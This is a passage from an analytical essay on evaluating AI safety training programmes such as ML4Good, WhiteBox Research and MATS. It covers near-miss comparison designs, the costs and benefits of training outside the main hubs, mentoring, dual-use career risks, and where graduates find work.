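Suppose a camp scores applicants out of 100 and accepts everyone with 70 or more. Ten of those accepted scored 70 to 74, and ten of those rejected scored 65 to 69. Eighteen months later, five of the ten accepted applicants and three of the ten rejected ones work full time in AI safety. The placement rate for the accepted group is 50%, but comparing it with the 30% rate for those who narrowly missed the cutoff suggests that the camp raised the rate by only 20 percentage points.

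The accepted group still scored slightly higher, so part of the gap might be due to ability. With more data, a researcher can use a regression discontinuity design, which means fitting one line to the results of applicants below the cut-off and another to the results of those above it, then measuring the jump between the lines at the cut-off. If ability explained the whole gap, results would rise smoothly with the score, with no jump.

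The method works best if scores near the cutoff are noisy, and some evidence suggests they are. In one exercise, a senior researcher compared early and later ratings of how promising 60 junior AI safety researchers were, on a ten-point scale. The average barely changed, but the changes in individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.37 points. The senior researcher had originally considered one of the two strongest performers "somewhat above average" and the other "below average".

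The auditor suggested full-time AI safety work at eighteen months as the main outcome and publications as a second. Anyone can look up both online, so the study wouldn't depend on rejected applicants answering a survey. It would need to handle applicants' privacy carefully, since they applied to get a place, not to take part in research. Programmes could also be tempted to analyse the data privately and share the results only if they looked good. To prevent this, one commenter suggested publishing the outcome definitions and planned analysis in advance, and having someone who doesn't know who was accepted classify the outcomes.

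A lottery among the best applicants would give stronger evidence, and some commenters wanted to see it tried in at least one round. MATS objected that its mentors volunteer their time and choose their own fellows, and that results take 6 to 18 months to appear. The near-miss design avoids the mentor problem because it uses decisions a programme has already made.

Randomisation may also be less essential than evaluators used to think, at least when they have very good data. Chetty, Fogel and colleagues (2026), in *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins*, used machine learning on people's work histories, demographics and locations to predict what trainees on American job programmes would have earned without training. Their estimates closely matched those from 37 randomised trials. But they had tax records for every American adult from 1999 to 2025, and AI safety programmes have nothing like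 this for a few hundred bootcamp alumni spread over dozens of countries.

Chetty and colleagues also found that the programmes that placed the most participants in jobs in their target sector raised earnings the most. So placement rates may be informative, at least for comparing programmes. But higher earnings don't necessarily mean a larger or better AI safety field, because a trainee can earn more by taking a job that someone else would have done equally well.

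### Top participants, faster careers and small samples

A commenter who had worked with ML4Good objected that in a cohort of 15, the three best participants might have more impact than the other 12 combined, and that the programme exists mainly for them. A near-miss comparison can't show how the programme affected those three, because nobody comparable was rejected. The commenter also disputed that the cut-off is arbitrary, since a programme can admit everyone who meets an absolute standard, but agreed that the 15th and 16th candidates would be much alike.

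The auditor answered a similar objection by saying that outstanding applicants are the most likely to enter the field without help. The programme might therefore make the most difference to people near the cut-off, even if each of them achieves less. The auditor agreed that the method measures the effect only at the cut-off, which makes it more useful for deciding whether to accept 70 people instead of 60 than for deciding whether a programme should exist.

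Neither side has the data to settle this. If a top participant will achieve ten times as much as an average one, then raising the top participant's chance of entering the field by 3 percentage points does as much good as raising the average participant's chance by 30. A small effect on the best people could therefore justify the programme, but it would be almost impossible to detect. But if selectors are as bad at identifying the best people in advance as the ratings of the 60 researchers suggest, some of those people will be near the cut-off, though in the commenter's experience the lowest-rated people accepted had never turned out to be among the best.

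Others argued that getting someone into the field sooner is valuable even if they would have arrived eventually. MATS describes this as its main goal. In its survey, 10% of alumni said the programme had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and another 14% said by one to six months. The auditor agreed and noted that this makes the comparison easier, because researchers can measure the time to a first job for both accepted and rejected applicants. Speed would matter a great deal if transformative AI is only a few years away, as many people in these programmes believe.

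The most practical objection is that cohorts are too small. With ten people on each side, as in the example above, a gap of 20 points means the camp could have lowered the rate or raised it by as much as 60 points. A programme could also mistake an imprecise result for proof that it had no effect. The auditor agreed that most programmes would be too small to study individually and suggested pooling their data.

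ML4Good might be able to run this comparison by itself. If the true rates were 50% and 30%, a researcher would need about 90 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. If each camp supplied the ten interviewees just above the line and the ten just below it, nine camps would be enough, and ML4Good planned twelve for 2025 alone. If the true gap were 10 points, the researcher would need about 350 people in each group, or roughly three years of camps at that pace. WhiteBox could not have run the comparison by itself, because its first cohort had only 13 fellows and 40 rejected applicants.

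However, ML4Good has a form for rejected applicants who want to apply again, and WhiteBox invited those it turned down to join its online community. Some of the comparison group will therefore have received some of the benefit, which would make the programmes look less effective than they are. ML4Good can allow for this by recording who later attended a camp, but it should still compare everyone according to the original decision. Dropping the people who came back would remove the most determined applicants from the rejected group and make the camps look better than they are.

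## Should AI safety training be built outside the main hubs?

People who run AI safety training outside the hubs have two aims. One is to find able people and help them into AI safety jobs, most of which are in the hubs. The other is to give a region its own researchers, teachers and institutions. These aims can conflict. If a WhiteBox fellow took a job in London, that would serve the first aim, but Manila would lose someone who could have taught the next cohort.

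### The case for regional training

One argument for training outside the hubs is that some people who could do good work in AI safety live far from them and have never come across the subject. Dana and colleagues thought France and other European countries had many such people, because most of the top talent there hadn't learned about the most dangerous risks from AI. EffiSciences was also impressed by the applicants when it opened its camps to other countries. WhiteBox Research made the same case for Southeast Asia, which has about 700 million people and barely any AI safety training.

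WhiteBox's survey of its first fellows is better evidence for training outside the hubs than a large population, which doesn't prove much because few people anywhere could do this work. On average, the fellows were "neutral" about becoming AI interpretability or safety researchers before the training phase, and afterwards it was one of their top three career plans. They may have overstated their interest to be polite to their teachers, but people who start out neutral probably wouldn't have entered the field without the training.

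Many of these people can't easily move. Renan Araujo, the grantmaker who gave WhiteBox its first $12,000, had spent a year and a half on Condor Camp, a search for talented students in Brazil. He wrote that visa limits keep many talented people out of the hubs. His essay *Thoughts about AI safety field-building in LMIC* (2023) adds that young people in low- and middle-income countries more often help pay their family's bills, and feel they can't interrupt a career for something unstable. Older professionals in rich countries have a similar problem. *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs*, which is mainly about North American cities, argues that someone with an established life in Seattle or Denver may never move to the Bay Area, however worried they are about AI.

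However, a person who couldn't get a visa to move to London before a camp still can't get one afterwards, so this part of the argument supports creating local or remote jobs at least as much as running local courses.

Training is also cheaper in some places. Oliveira told Gaspar that venues were very expensive in the UK and that camps cost much less in Brazil or Colombia. ML4Good had run a camp for 20 people for as little as €22,000, or €1,100 each, compared with an average of €1,500. The saving is worthwhile but limited, because staff cost more than the venue. The cheap camp would be worse value if it moved people into AI safety at less than 73% of the average camp's rate.

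The savings could be larger for a researcher who stays for years. WhiteBox Research's 2023 proposal, *1.9 FTE for 9 months to pilot a training program in Manila*, puts rent for a furnished one-bedroom flat in the city at $250–400 a month. The founders hoped that low costs, widespread English and relaxed visa rules would also attract researchers from abroad.

Finally, a local group can work with its own country's universities and government. Two of the 40 students on EffiSciences' accredited university course agreed to teach it the following year. Dana and colleagues hoped that academic recognition would spare students from choosing between a university career and AI safety. CeSIA says that about 100 students a year at the École normale supérieure in Paris and at Saclay now use its textbook.

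The case for training people outside the hubs is strongest in governance. Some government jobs require citizenship or a security clearance, and the work often has to happen in a particular capital, so a group in London can't simply send someone to do it in Brasília. Local groups can also do damage. Araujo warned that officials who first meet AI safety through an amateurish group may turn to other lobbies and never come back. He had heard of professors in Brazil, India and Mexico warning students that the field was like a doomsday cult. He advised newcomers to start with small training projects and get criticism from experienced people before approaching decision-makers.

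### Would the money do more near the hubs?

Araujo raised this objection when he funded WhiteBox. He worried that the founders wouldn't find enough talented people, and that training people around existing hubs might be more cost-effective. He noted that this applied to every programme outside the hubs. But funders had tried so few of them that the information alone seemed worth the money to him, in case there were easy gains.

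That was a good answer in 2023, particularly for a grant of $12,000. It gets weaker as programmes multiply, because funders learn less from the tenth camp outside the hubs than from the first. It also depends on someone measuring the results. A funder who hears that 20 people enjoyed a camp in Colombia still doesn't know whether the same money would have done more in London. ML4Good can test this more easily than most, because it runs much the same camp in the UK and on other continents.

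Araujo also worried that the most talented people would get international opportunities anyway. This is probably true of some WhiteBox fellows. An olympiad medallist from Manila has a good chance of getting into a foreign university, though that might not lead them to work on AI safety.

*There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* concedes that new hubs could do more harm than good if they draw people away from the Bay Area, Washington or London, even if they help people who can't move. But it also argues that too much concentration causes groupthink, and that the different priorities of the British and Californian communities have improved debate in both. Drawing people away is a minor concern for an eight-day camp, because most participants already live outside the hubs. It matters more for the organisers, since someone who can build a good local group could often do something valuable in a hub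 instead.

The same essay, which uses "hub" to mean a shared office for AI safety work, says that a city's community struggles to grow without an office, but nobody wants to open an office in a city without a community. Training is a cheap way to begin, because a camp needs a house for only eight days.

### Why not send people to Berkeley?

Gaurav Yadav, the community organiser who doubted WhiteBox's choice of subject, thought another hub might be useful, but he couldn't reconcile this with the idea that people interested in alignment might gain more by visiting Berkeley. WhiteBox Research agreed that a visit was valuable for those with the means, but said many potential researchers in Southeast Asia would find Berkeley expensive or hard to get to, especially while funding was scarce.

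The reply holds for people who can't go, but it doesn't address Yadav's point about people who can. Being in a hub probably helps them. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Employers relied most on having worked with a candidate or on a strong recommendation from a trusted colleague, ahead of credentials, interviews and even publications. Such recommendations are much easier to earn in Berkeley than in Manila.

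But a beginner who can't yet code a transformer won't get much from a week at a hub among people who do it for a living. It makes more sense to teach the basics near home and then help the strongest graduates travel to a hub. WhiteBox was in effect doing this when it made a place at a programme like MATS one of its goals.

### Who would mentor them?

Yadav's last concern was that only one member of WhiteBox's team seemed to have formal experience in interpretability, which wasn't enough for 10 to 15 students. Araujo also expected mentoring to be the main difficulty. The founders replied that Urzo had taught classes of more than 40. They planned to advise the students themselves during the research phase, with guidance from an outside researcher.

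In practice, WhiteBox Research relied more on outsiders. It found its three mentors and took on a second adviser, the interpretability researcher Lee Sharkey. At 45 minutes a week for three months, a mentor would have given each fellow or pair about ten hours. That isn't much time for learning to do research, but it is reasonable for a small problem if someone local can help between meetings.

AI Safety South Africa, a group in Cape Town, used a similar arrangement for more advanced people. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* describes the three-month programme, which ended in April 2026. Its ten fellows had mentors from Google DeepMind, MIT and the University of Toronto, among others, and research managers who helped with their projects and careers.

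A small programme can manage without senior researchers in its own city, but it still draws on the same limited pool of them. A mentor who spends an hour with a fellow in Cape Town can't spend that hour with someone in London. ML4Good mostly avoids this problem because it teaches a set course and needs good teachers more than senior researchers. It also trains some co-teachers to lead later camps as it expands into new regions.

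### Could the training speed up AI instead?

Technical safety research uses many of the same skills as capabilities work, which makes AI systems more powerful, and Araujo called interpretability "quite dual-use". He worried that the first such programme in Southeast Asia might create more excitement about building AI than about making it safe. He accepted the risk because the founders understood it, and because AI was already so popular that one small course wouldn't add much to the excitement.

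The founders also thought the risk was small. They promised to restrict the sharing of dangerous information, remove repeat offenders, and refuse support to anyone who wanted a capabilities job at a top lab. Beyond that, they trusted that people who would make good alignment researchers would eventually be persuaded by the arguments for safety.

This trust is the weakest part of their answer. In his essay, Araujo described people who had accepted the arguments, left a poorer country for a fellowship, and ended up doing capabilities research at a lab. Refusing them further support at that point doesn't help much, because they already have the skills.

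Still, fairly few alumni of later-stage programmes are known to have gone into capabilities work. In an early MATS survey, three former fellows said they were working on AI capabilities. In a dataset of more than 600 alumni from nine fellowships, roughly 80% worked in AI safety and about 4.5% worked at frontier AI companies outside their safety teams. The person who compiled it made both estimates quickly, and some of that 4.5% may not work on capabilities. If the figures are about right, and the fellowships made an equal difference to both groups, the fellowships would do net harm only if each person in the smaller group did more than about 18 times as much harm as a safety worker does good. That seems unlikely, since frontier companies have no shortage of applicants. Alumni of regional bootcamps may make different career choices, particularly where ordinary AI companies are hiring but safety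 organisations are not.

### Do graduates have anywhere to go?

EffiSciences ran into this problem almost immediately. In 2023, Dana and colleagues described the existing routes into research as "clogged". They could interest and train students, but many then failed to find a first internship or research programme. Many of the best students on the university course wanted an internship in France but could find none there related to AI safety. EffiSciences took on one research intern, planned to offer more places, and considered starting a laboratory in Paris.

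There are now far more research programmes and far more people applying to them. A spring 2026 EA Forum review of hiring needs forecast that 2,000 to 2,500 people would graduate from research fellowships that year. Many of these fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. If all 250 people ML4Good trains in a year applied to a fellowship that accepts 3%, and did no better than other applicants, seven or eight would get in. These figures are rough because the reviewer was new to AI safety and took the acceptance rates from their own unpublished work.

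The review found that the field has too few research managers, grantmakers, experienced operations staff and senior researchers who can supervise others. It concluded that new training programmes could still be very useful if they produced people who can fill these roles.

MATS heard much the same in its interviews. Even organisations with money to hire couldn't take on many juniors, because each senior researcher can supervise only a few. They expected to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years as AI does more of it, but they still valued the kind of machine learning teaching that bootcamps provide. MATS itself trains junior researchers, so it had little reason to exaggerate how hard they are to place.

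ML4Good's move towards experienced professionals fits these findings, but professionals struggle to get hired too. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 18 experienced people trying to enter the field and seven organisation leaders and recruiters. One organisation received 670 applications for a single job, yet posts often stayed open for months. One senior applicant went through eight stages in eight months for a role managing a small team. Another said that in-person work tests lasting several days are hard for people who live outside a few places, because of travel, visas and time off. Most of the applicants interviewed came forward after an earlier article on the same subject, so frustrated applicants may be overrepresented.

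Regional training does little good if it only adds more applicants. Its graduates need to be better than the people employers already turn down, or able to do something those people can't, such as advise a government in its own language.

### Do graduates stay?

There is little public evidence on where alumni end up living. The destinations ML4Good advertises include the UK AI Safety Institute in London, MATS and the Centre for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, the European Commission in Brussels, and two French organizations, CeSIA and SaferAI. None of these six is in Latin America or Asia. Such a short list is weak evidence, but it is consistent with people going where the employers are.

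The best regional figures come from a different programme, Condor Camp, which trained 24 people in South Africa in November 2024. Eight applied for entry-level positions, all eight passed the first screening, and two reached the later stages. Six were building local AI safety groups, including the first at the universities of the Witwatersrand and Stellenbosch. These are the organisers' own counts, and the groups were very new, but more participants were building local groups than had reached the later stages of an application.

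Such people can stay only if someone nearby will employ them. This has changed most in France, where students couldn't find a relevant internship in 2023 but ML4Good alumni have since gone to work at CeSIA and SaferAI. France is rich and has excellent universities, though, so it is a poor guide to what will happen in Colombia.

In South Africa, the Cape Town fellowship accepted about one in a hundred applicants, and its fellows came from eight countries, including India, Brazil and the United States. The Cooperative AI Foundation saw it partly as an investment in Africa's young AI safety community. According to AI Safety South Africa's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*, the University of Cape Town's AI Initiative was to provide research positions. The university will also host an African Hub for AI Safety, Security and Peace, according to Engineering News' *UK backs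 new AI initiatives in Africa to promote safe, inclusive innovation*. The initiative and the hub could both become local employers. AI Safety South Africa was the advertised partner for ML4Good's April 2026 camp, but the fellowship ended that month, so none of its fellows can have come through the camp.

AI Safety Diliman, a newer group in Metro Manila, planned to present its first governance cohort's work in Quezon City in May 2026. Manila Bulletin's *Philippine researchers push for contextual AI governance* (2026) describes the projects. One tested how language models answer questions about the impeachment of Sara Duterte, and another brought together outsourcing workers whose jobs AI is changing. Few people in Berkeley would have thought of either project. There is no public sign that WhiteBox's fellows or founders were involved, so WhiteBox can't take credit for the group.

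Local groups are fragile. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, which ended a large source of AI safety funding, many projects in poorer countries slowed down or closed. Araujo observed that when funding returned months later, some people had moved on and others no longer wanted to take the risk.

### What should the programmes count?

A programme meant to supply people to the hubs should measure how many participants take jobs or research places there who wouldn't otherwise have done so, how soon they start, and what it cost to get them there. A programme meant to build lasting local capacity should check after two or three years how many alumni still work on AI safety in the region, how many teach or supervise others, and whether the groups they started have survived a change of leader.

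WhiteBox wanted to build a lasting community in Southeast Asia, but its published goals for the first cohort covered only solved problems, fellowship places and hours of work. It could have met all of these goals even if every fellow had moved to London. ML4Good already surveys its alumni, so it could ask where they work and whether they have taught or hired anyone there. It should also ask those who moved away whether they mentor anyone back home, since a researcher in London can mentor someone in Manila through a 45-minute video call each week.
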